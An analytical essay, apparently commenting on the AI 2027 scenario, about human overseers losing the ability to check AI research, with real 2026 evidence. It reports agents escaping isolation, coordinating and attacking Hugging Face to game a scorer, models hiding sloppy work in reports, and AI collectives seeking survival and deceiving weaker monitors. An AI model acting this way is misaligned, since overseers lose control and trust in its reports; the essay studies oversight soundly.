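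The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. Anthropic's own chart, which Willison (2026) annotated with model release dates in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Anthropic also moved to a new review system over the summer, so a change in September may not be the same size as one in May. Still, the number of daily changes grew several-fold in a few months, much faster than a company could train reviewers.

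Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes the company's coding agent, has published the most detail about how it copes. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes checking every change line by line as "incredibly difficult if not impossible" at this pace, so the team has moved most of the reading to machines:

- Before a change goes up for review, Claude runs the tests and a second agent checks the code without having seen the earlier work.
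- More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real.
- An automatic classifier judges the risk and asks for approval from nobody, one person or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person.
- Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly turn off or reverse a change that causes trouble.

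The Claude Code team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so it has given up on having a second person read every change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and nobody on the team fully understands the code.

Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is some of the best evidence that checking can keep up with AI output when people read only a small part of it. But if the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. The figures also come from the company that sells the tool, and they count only mistakes that someone noticed, so a subtle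 backdoor wouldn't show up in them.

Reviewers elsewhere are having a harder time. In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large, unnamed software company. (Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.) Of the developers who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. About a third of reviewers said they were less thorough than they wanted to be at least half the time. Of the developers who could compare, 49% said they more often met code authors who couldn't explain their own changes, and 26% said they met them less often.

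Most of these developers already use AI to review code, and 78% thought it made their reviews better. But those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI slows them down. Either way, AI hasn't removed the overload. The survey found no clear rise in changes merged before someone who wanted to review them had done so, so the main effect seems to be more hurried reading. The findings rely on people's own impressions, and only 9% of those invited answered.

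*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar results from a smaller survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code.

### Too many papers and too many hypotheses

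Expert review of research has come under similar strain. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027, STOC lists 1,665 papers. Even if only one person reads each paper, each of the 99 committee members will have about 17 to read, and the committee has three months to decide.

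STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI tools that let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. Submissions have also grown at other conferences, such as the machine learning conference ICLR, which received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Some of the extra papers must be good, since AI has helped to solve many open problems, but reviewers have to check those too.

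STOC's new rules put more of the burden on authors. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public and carries its authors' names. Reviewers may use AI, though the committee expects them to judge the work themselves. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining it. Watching all the videos would take nearly 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them. The instructions also allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

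This rule lets reviewers screen out, with little effort, papers that their authors don't understand. Reviewers can't use it to determine whether a proof is correct, and they could reject a correct AI-written proof because the author explained it badly. OpenBrain couldn't copy the rule because Agent-3 would be in the author's role, and Agent-3 is very good at making its work look impressive.

In other sciences, experiments are more often the bottleneck than reading. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have favoured frequent AI users, and Google employees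 led the study.

Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, so most of them still keep much of the time they save. They can because each scientist checks work they asked for, at their own pace.

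Scientists also seem to check AI output more where it matters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the share they checked is probably higher.

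How hard it is to check a result depends on the field. Codreanu told Hall that people can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but have to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. AI research falls somewhere in between. OpenBrain can repeat an experiment on its own computers, but compute is its scarcest resource, and every repeat uses some that could have gone to a new experiment.

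## June to September 2027: AI copies work as a company within the company

By June 2027, OpenBrain's 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and release code on their own. *AI 2027* describes them as a giant corporation of AIs inside OpenBrain, with its own subdivisions and managers. In January each human researcher managed a team of AIs, but now AIs manage other AIs as well.

Every day the copies run huge numbers of small machine learning experiments and report the results up the chain of command. Running the copies takes 6% of OpenBrain's compute, and the experiments take 25%. Each copy uses the equivalent of about 2.4 H100 chips to run and ten more for its experiments. Human researchers still give high-level feedback, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the copies produce.

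By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 have taken over the research. They think so fast that they do roughly a year of work every week.

### How the copies learn to work together

AI 2027 treats large-scale coordination as a skill that even capable models have to learn. Large organisations made of Agent-2 copies don't work very well, and in March coordination at that scale is still one of Agent-3's weak skills. OpenBrain improves it through training. In earlier exercises, a copy got some chips and had to program and run experiments. In the new ones, it gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection, some research problems and a thousand other copies to work with. More impressive research earns a higher score. Agent-4's training goes further, with whole virtual corporations of copies working on long tasks. Most of these tasks are simulated, but some are real AI research.

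A group score encourages copies to divide up the work and share useful results, but also to impress the grader. If exaggerated reports earn higher scores, a thousand copies learn to exaggerate together, and none of them gains by objecting.

### What copying, merging and shared memory make possible

A human company may need years to find and train a good researcher, but OpenBrain can copy its best AI researcher or manager as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. *What fully automated firms will look like* gives the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and follow a single plan.

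AI 2027 also lists merging as an advantage without explaining it. OpenBrain's training method suggests how merging might work. Many copies attempt a hard problem, OpenBrain keeps the best attempts, and the next version of the model learns to get the same results with less computation. OpenBrain has updated its models almost continuously since January, so every copy can soon have a skill that a few copies worked out, whereas people in a human company would have to teach it to each other.

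Copies can also share a memory. Agent-3's long-term memory consists of vectors instead of text. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents in a company or a type of job. One copy can therefore use what another has learned without either writing anything a person could read. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory for this reason.

### Coordination costs and shared mistakes

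Large organisations spend much of their effort on coordination. With 250,000 copies, there are about 31 billion possible pairs, so the copies can't all consult each other and need managers. AI 2027 doesn't include an organisation chart, but if each manager directed ten others, about 225,000 copies would do research under six layers of managers, who would number about 25,000.

If every manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the report at the top is 1/225,000 as long as everything the researchers wrote. A warning that each manager passes on with 90% probability gets through all six layers only 53% of the time (0.9^6). Shared memory would help the copies avoid this problem, because any copy could look up the original result, but it would help the human staff much less, since they can't read the memory.

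Copied managers also share their workers' blind spots. If an AI Sundar reviewed every code change at Google, a mistake that one copy couldn't see would probably get past all of them. Somebody among 30,000 human managers would be more likely to notice it.

### Two large groups of agents in 2026

The closest real examples so far are much smaller than Agent-3's organisation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. It appeared to be an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the system's function was still unknown in early October.

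The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work if an agent did no more in an hour than a person. But a database search is fairly easy to divide, because each agent can search a different part without knowing much about what the others find. The result is good evidence that a thousand copies can work in parallel, but weaker evidence that they can run something like a company.

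It's also unclear how much of the work the agents did unaided. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work from the Copenhagen team. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. Hunt writes that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

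The other group organised itself without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the group, received over a thousand transcripts, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

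The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, parts of which other agents passed on. Of the 30 randomly chosen agents the investigators followed, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also set up mailboxes, named owners for shared files, and used labels such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Together they did things that the investigators thought even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

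The agents often coordinated poorly. The main coordinator complained about duplicated effort. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. After another agent accidentally impersonated a peer, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

The group also wasted a lot of work on a shared mistake. Within hours it had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Most of the group's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began went into trying to get around this nonexistent check.

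Still, these agents ran on models older than the story's Agent-2 and set up a working organisation in a few days. This suggests that AI 2027 may underestimate organisations of Agent-2 copies, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work for 250,000 copies over several months. With ten agents to a manager, a group of a thousand needs only three layers of management.

### Why the authors treat the collective as one actor

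By September, when OpenBrain's employees say things like "Agent-4 thinks that", they mean all the copies together. *AI 2027* uses the name the same way, and argues in a footnote that the Agent-4 collective is much more uniform than any human organisation and has far fewer internal factions.

AI 2027 also argues that the collective and its medium-sized subdivisions try to preserve themselves and gain influence, even though individual copies don't mind being shut down. Copies start and stop all the time as part of ordinary research, and one that resisted would hold up the work. Groups behave differently because survival and resources help with almost any other goal, and because groups that don't pursue them tend to get outcompeted, as happens with companies and bureaucracies.

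Competition can have this effect only if some groups do better than others and pass on whatever made them succeed. OpenBrain's subdivisions could meet both conditions. They would compete for scarce compute, and those that got more would produce more results. If OpenBrain trained its next model on those results, every copy could pick up the successful subdivisions' habits, including defending their budgets. The exercises with a thousand copies could have a similar effect, but only if a team could gain by holding on to resources, and the number of chips appears to be fixed in the exercise that AI 2027 describes.

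The argument is weaker for the collective as a whole, because competition has had little chance to select among collectives. There is only one Agent-4 collective, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. That would increase competition, but three companies are still very few to select among. OpenBrain would also retrain a model that openly resisted shutdown, which favours models that avoid shutdown without appearing to try.

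For the whole collective, AI 2027 therefore has to rely mostly on its other reason, that survival is useful for almost any goal. This is plausible if the copies share goals that take a long time to achieve. It doesn't require each copy to value its own survival, because the others can continue its work if it stops.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident often behaved this way. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". Some ended their runs early as a result. The agents also behaved very similarly, although they came from more than one OpenAI model. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks.

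But these agents still cared about their own results. One removed an experiment shortly before submitting its answer because the experiment might have caused it to fail. Another agreed to sacrifice its run, then stalled for two hours until a peer pressed it to keep its promise. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they weren't giving up much.

The incident is better evidence of cooperation than of a collective trying to survive, because the agents' shared aim was to pass the test. Activity dropped when the main coordinators' runs ended, but Wijk and colleagues found that later agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its system of signed messages. A shared record can therefore preserve a group's habits after its members have stopped running, even if no one intends it to.

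It's also unclear what Agent-4 would be preserving. In the race ending it designs its own replacement, Agent-5, so it must care more about its goals than about its own weights. The critique *AI 2027 Response* questions whether Agent-4 could trust its successor after only a month of work on the problem. If it couldn't, parts of the collective might disagree about whether to go ahead with Agent-5, and treating them as a single actor would be less accurate.

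### The staff as a board of directors

AI 2027 compares Agent-4's relationship with OpenBrain's staff to OpenBrain's relationship with its board of directors. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, used the same comparison before a US Senate subcommittee. He said that people today are like managers with AI employees. If companies automate AI research, he said, people will be like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, and will rely on AI-written explanations to understand what is happening. He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and expected groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

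A board can overrule or dismiss a company's managers, but most of what it knows about the company comes from them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and uses boards as one of its examples.

In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, look for a project to pursue. The principal has a probability *E* of finding out what the projects are worth, and the agent has a probability *e*. If the principal finds out, she chooses the project that is best for her, worth *B*. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* is higher when their interests are closer, up to a maximum of 1. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, the principal can expect:

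*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB*

When the principal knows nothing about the possible projects, she approves whatever the agent proposes. Turning it down would gain her nothing, and a project she picked blindly might be much worse. The agent therefore has the real authority, even though she still has formal authority.

At OpenBrain, *e* is close to 1 because Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Suppose the staff can properly judge one proposal in a hundred, so *E* is 0.01, and the best project is worth 100. Agent-4 then effectively makes 99% of the decisions. How much OpenBrain loses by giving up real authority depends on how closely the AIs' goals match people's. If *α* is 0.9, OpenBrain still gets about 90 of the possible 100, but if *α* is 0.1, it gets about 11.

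Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that make principals more likely to approve proposals without checking them. A principal with too many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work. When a decision is urgent, the principal has less time to investigate and sometimes does best not to. OpenBrain has both problems, since it runs hundreds of thousands of copies and DeepCent is close behind.

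A principal also checks less when she thinks the agent's interests are close to hers. In the model, she knows how close they are, but OpenBrain doesn't know how close Agent-4's interests are to its own. If it trusts Agent-4 too much, it will do less of the checking that could reveal its mistake. Over the summer, Agent-3 gains the company's trust by giving good advice on short-term decisions, such as how to allocate resources. This is weak evidence that its advice is good on decisions whose results take years to appear, and even weaker evidence about Agent-4, which is a different AI.

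An agent whose interests differ from the principal's also has a reason to keep the principal uninformed, because a principal who knew more might overrule the agent. In the race ending, for example, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations of its research, since people who understood its discoveries could use them to align it.

An uninformed principal who knows that some projects would harm her can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent proves it harmless. This works only if she can verify the proof. OpenBrain could demand proof that Agent-5 will be safe before letting Agent-4 build it, but the company has no reliable way to check a model's goals, so it would have to settle for assurances.

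The principal can also let work go ahead and stop it later, but she will stop it only if she discovers that continuing would do her more harm than stopping. For OpenBrain, stopping Agent-4 could mean losing its lead over DeepCent, so suspicion alone may not be enough. OpenBrain's authority is only formal when people can't judge Agent-4's proposals or verify its assurances, and when refusing would do more harm than they can show Agent-4 would cause.

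The comparison with a board understates the staff's power in some ways. Unlike a board, the staff can retrain the AIs they oversee, erase their memories or put the same question to a thousand separate copies. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers who expect the board to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. This drawback of close supervision may not apply to AIs. AI 2027 gives no sign that Agent-4 would work less hard for this reason, although checking its work would still take time.

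In other ways the staff are worse off than a board. Directors who distrust the chief executive can question other employees, bring in outside auditors or hire a replacement. At OpenBrain, almost all the workers are copies of the model under suspicion, including those in charge of cybersecurity. *What fully automated firms will look like* says that a company of copies has no principal-agent problem, because none of its workers has aims that conflict with the company's. Even if the copies had no such problem among themselves, OpenBrain's staff would still have one with the collective. They could bring back Agent-3, but it is less capable and also misaligned, though it isn't plotting against them.

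The model also assumes that a principal can always raise her chance of understanding a project by putting in more effort. By September, OpenBrain's researchers are already working in shifts around the clock but can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing.

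## June to August 2027: researchers lose the ability to judge the AIs' work

In the story, AIs take over coding in March 2027 but need until August to match the best human researchers' taste. In January, Agent-2 chooses experiments about as well as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. By June, only the company's best scientists can improve on Agent-3's choices. In August, OpenBrain reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, when its AI matches even those scientists.

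*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) splits research taste into strategic taste, or picking the right problem, and tactical taste, or finding a good way to attack it. Both are harder to train than coding. *AI 2027* attributes this to slower feedback and a shortage of data. A test can show within minutes whether a program works, but a research direction may take months to produce results.

OpenBrain gets around the problem by having its AI coders build new training exercises. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest exercises in which a model predicts an experiment's result before the run or, knowing nothing of the past six months, guesses which research from that period became important. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the necessary taste. If it didn't, they thought human researchers would need about four years to close the gap. In their simulation, AI help cuts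 the median wait to about four months, close to the five months in the story.

### The staff in June

By June, most of OpenBrain's researchers can't contribute anything useful. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. Others sit at their screens and watch performance climb. The best researchers no longer write code, but they still help choose experiments and plan.

When researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report explaining that they tested it in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. At a multiplier of 10x, those three weeks put the researchers 30 weeks of normal algorithmic progress behind their own company.

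In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers work long hours, in shifts around the clock, because the AIs never stop. They are burning themselves out, but they know that these are the last months in which their work matters. Every morning they wake up to another week's worth of progress. This fits a tenfold research speedup, since the 16 hours between eight-hour working days would contain nearly seven days of progress. In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3 but still better than the company's typical employee.

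The reports about old ideas also show how people start to lose the ability to judge the research. A researcher who receives one can believe it, read the experiment's records, or ask for a repeat. Reading takes time the researcher doesn't have, and a repeat uses scarce compute, so most people would probably believe the report. If Agent-3 had tested the idea badly, its report might look just as convincing.

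### What a 50% slowdown implies

AI 2027 estimates that removing all of OpenBrain's human researchers would slow its research by 50%, from ten times the speed of human researchers working alone to five times.

On this estimate, the staff contribute more in June than ever before. Their help adds five times as much progress as the whole company could make without AI. Good advice has more effect when 250,000 copies of the AI act on it, so the staff can contribute this much even though the scenario describes people staring at screens.

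AI 2027 doesn't explain where the 50% figure comes from, and the figure combines people who help a lot with people who do nothing or get in the way. OpenBrain might speed up if it removed only the micromanagers.

In June, OpenBrain would lose half its speed if it cut people out of the research. Their advice is useful only if they understand the work, so OpenBrain has a commercial reason to keep them informed. By August, the AIs no longer need the advice, and most of that reason is gone. People then read the research mainly to check it, and OpenBrain's managers will see any time spent explaining it to them as a delay.

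### Why checking can be easier than producing

People who can no longer contribute to research may still be able to evaluate it. For example, a mathematician may be able to follow every step of a proof they could never have found. Oversight requires only the ability to evaluate, so OpenBrain's staff could in principle become useless as researchers but remain good overseers.

This hope rests on the idea that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works.

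People can check much of AI research without being able to do it themselves. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, however clever the mathematician or AI that wrote it, so people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Tests can show whether code meets the requirements they check. If Agent-3 reports that a new method halves the cost of training, OpenBrain's staff can train a model with it and measure the cost without understanding why the method works.

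Agent-3's judgments about which research direction is most promising are harder to check. To know whether it chose well, the staff would have to know what the rejected directions would have produced, and OpenBrain doesn't have the compute to try them all.

Experts often disagree about such choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude. Four researchers rated each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards it was 68%, counting only the preferences that researchers felt strongly about.

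For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had clearly scored higher. Even on these, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. People were still better judges than AIs in August 2026, and talking to each other seemed to help, but they still often disagreed. If a company compared eight proposals in a knockout tournament and each comparison picked the better one 77% of the time, the best proposal would win all three of its rounds only 46% of the time. At 60%, it would win 22% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because most real choices are closer than the 92 pairs. Researchers could also agree and be wrong, since the test compares their opinions with each other and not with results.

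Safety arguments are hard to check for a different reason. One demonstration can show that a method works, but a safe model is one that won't do anything terrible in any situation it meets, and even a thousand good results don't establish that. The situations that matter most, such as a model having a real opportunity to take control, may also be impossible to create safely.

People can still find flaws in these arguments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things. METR could reject the argument without knowing whether the model was dangerous. This is encouraging, because overseers can insist on a better argument before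 they approve anything. But if Agent-3 wrote the argument and could anticipate every objection, its reviewers would learn much less from finding no flaws.

### Honesty where people can check it

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's limited ability to check answers also affects what the AIs learn. Its graders can recognise honest answers on well-defined machine learning tasks, so Agent-3 learns to be honest about those. On other questions it learns to seem honest, because the graders can only reward answers for seeming honest.

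For example, if a user asks about politics, it gives the median view of news organisations and educated elites, unless it knows that the user believes something else, in which case it agrees with the user. If OpenBrain's staff ask about the AI race, it gives a balanced-sounding answer that they would like to hear, which is that there are serious theoretical concerns but current methods seem to be working well so far.

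If this is right, Agent-3 is least reliable on the questions where people most need its help. The staff can check whether a training method saves compute, but they never had a way to grade Agent-3's honesty on questions like whether its successor will be safe. Agent-3 has the same problem when it makes a real attempt to align Agent-4, and it fails partly because it can't tell success from failure well enough.

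There is some evidence for this pattern in real models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs that often make sloppy or incomplete work look good. This happens mostly on larger or harder tasks, outside ordinary software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the result. Models that continue the project usually don't report the problem, probably in part because the earlier write-up convinces them.

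The post relies heavily on its author's experience. Hard-to-check tasks are often harder, so models have more failures to hide in them. AI 2027 also assumes, without showing it, that honesty doesn't spread far beyond the tasks people can check. A model might instead learn to be honest in general, since one rule for all questions is simpler than two.

### Measuring research taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to rely on surveys for research taste, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it directly by testing how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when it is given a problem.

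They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and defending models against malicious prompts. The model they were testing could only describe experiments in words. A separate AI coder, the same one in every test, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts had the same coder and the same amount of chip time, but they couldn't use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt set the standard for that task.

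The main score is efficiency. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

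This is strong evidence that AI 2027 was right to predict that AI research taste would improve quickly. With 24 experts and eight tasks, an average of three people tried each task, and the best of three randomly chosen people is on average at the 75th percentile of their group. Opus 5.5 beat that standard in October 2026, while in the story Agent-2 is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists three months later. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people differ, and because Jaffe and Sherburn measured tactical taste, not strategic taste.

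Other results in the study suggest that people can still contribute. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they got there, doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this isn't necessarily a weakness compared with people.

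The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. If OpenBrain's AI copies tried 10,000 useless ideas without repeating the experiments, and each idea had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, they would report about 500 false discoveries.

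In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But the drops fit the idea that AIs do best when someone has defined success for them.

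Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on one of the exercises that Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested, predicting an experiment's score before the run. On 1,173 experiments, models had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030. This improvement is much slower than the trend in efficiency.

Jaffe and Sherburn added the efficiency trend to the AI Futures Model, the AI 2027 team's newer model, using Kokotajlo's settings. The chance that better taste alone would keep speeding up progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that strategic taste improves just as fast, and that efficiency on a single chip carries over to research at the scale of a leading company.

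### AI safety research without human ideas

Something like the June scene has already happened in a narrow part of safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop their own methods, and the best AI methods did better than theirs. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

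The people had only eight hours and might have done better with a month. The agents were also working towards scores on public benchmarks, a kind of task that suits them. The agents' methods still worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on larger models. People could judge the results, even though their own ideas hadn't helped, because they had tests that the agents hadn't trained on.

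In an earlier experiment, agents also outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs should take over well-specified problems like this one so that people can work on vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. This division of labour leaves people with the questions they disagree on most, and in the story it lasts only until August.

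Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher and one of Lean's early developers, doubts that good scores on alignment tests would show that a model is aligned. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Selsam calls most AI research a well-defined game of improving a few measurements. Selsam expects measurements of alignment to improve too, but increasingly because models recognise tests and can look good in them.

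### Relying on the AIs' explanations

Selsam also writes in the statement that human researchers at AI companies are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Kokotajlo quoted in the Senate testimony, Selsam says that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Selsam barely looks at raw code any more, and finds it hard to keep engaging deeply with the models' explanations and proposals all day.

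This is one person's account, in a document written to warn people about AI. But Selsam admits to a bad habit, which people seldom invent, and describes it as common. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best researchers wear themselves out trying to keep up, whereas Selsam describes people who could check more than they do but let the model explain things because that is easier. If others work this way, human judgement could weaken from lack of practice well before AI research becomes too difficult to follow.

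People who rely on explanations can also be misled if the explanations are biased. Selsam fears that models may soon slant their advice about alignment, perhaps because they have preferences about how their supervisors will react or how companies will train future models. A researcher who still read the code and raw results might notice the bias.

Selsam didn't think AIs had automated research yet. Coding had sped up dramatically, but people still had to design and interpret ambiguous experiments, and Selsam saw no clear trend there. A month later, TasteVal found a trend, at least for small experiments with clear scores.

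### Can a weaker judge assess a stronger model?

Research on scalable oversight studies how a less capable judge can supervise a more capable AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested such supervision with four games between language models. In each game, an overseer tries to find the truth or prevent harm, and one or more opponents try to stop the overseer.

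They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on a system borrowed from chess. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times out of eleven. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes inspection helps to inspect a stronger one.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from being smarter |
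|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseer |

These figures mostly support the scenario. Even the 51.7% for debate is hardly a success, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

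The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, smarter opponents did no better against a given overseer, while smarter overseers did better. OpenBrain's staff don't get any smarter between June and August, but if a stronger AI isn't much better at fooling the same judge, they could keep judging its work for longer, and AI assistants might help them judge it better. In Backdoor Code, smarter opponents won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.

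All the overseers were AIs, so the results don't directly show how well human overseers would do. The opponents were also told to deceive, and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a human. A model that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at it.

Debate is the most promising of the four for human judges, because neither side gains much from being persuasive if its opponent is equally persuasive. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a judge became more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. A researcher at OpenBrain who couldn't follow an experiment could ask one copy of Agent-3 to defend it and another to attack it, then decide which made the better case. This works only if the second copy tries to win and doesn't hide the same failures as the first.

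## September 2027: weaker AIs supervise stronger ones

By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does OpenBrain's research and an older model, Agent-3, checks its work. Many copies of Agent-3 review every line of code that Agent-4 writes and report suspicious activity to the staff. Agent-3 also tests whether Agent-4 has the goals that OpenBrain intended. The staff can barely follow the research themselves, so they get much of what they know about Agent-4 from Agent-3's reports.

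OpenBrain had a similar arrangement in April, when Agent-2 read Agent-3's work. But AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, whereas Agent-3 is misaligned. Agent-3 cares more about what looks good to its supervisors than about what is actually good, though it isn't plotting against the company.

### From Agent-4 to Agent-3 to the staff

For a warning about Agent-4 to reach the staff, Agent-3 must notice the problem and the staff must then learn about it from Agent-3.

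Agent-3 has trouble noticing problems with Agent-4, because Agent-4 is much more capable and knows how to look good to Agent-3. Agent-4 probably learned this in training, where copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 graded its behaviour.

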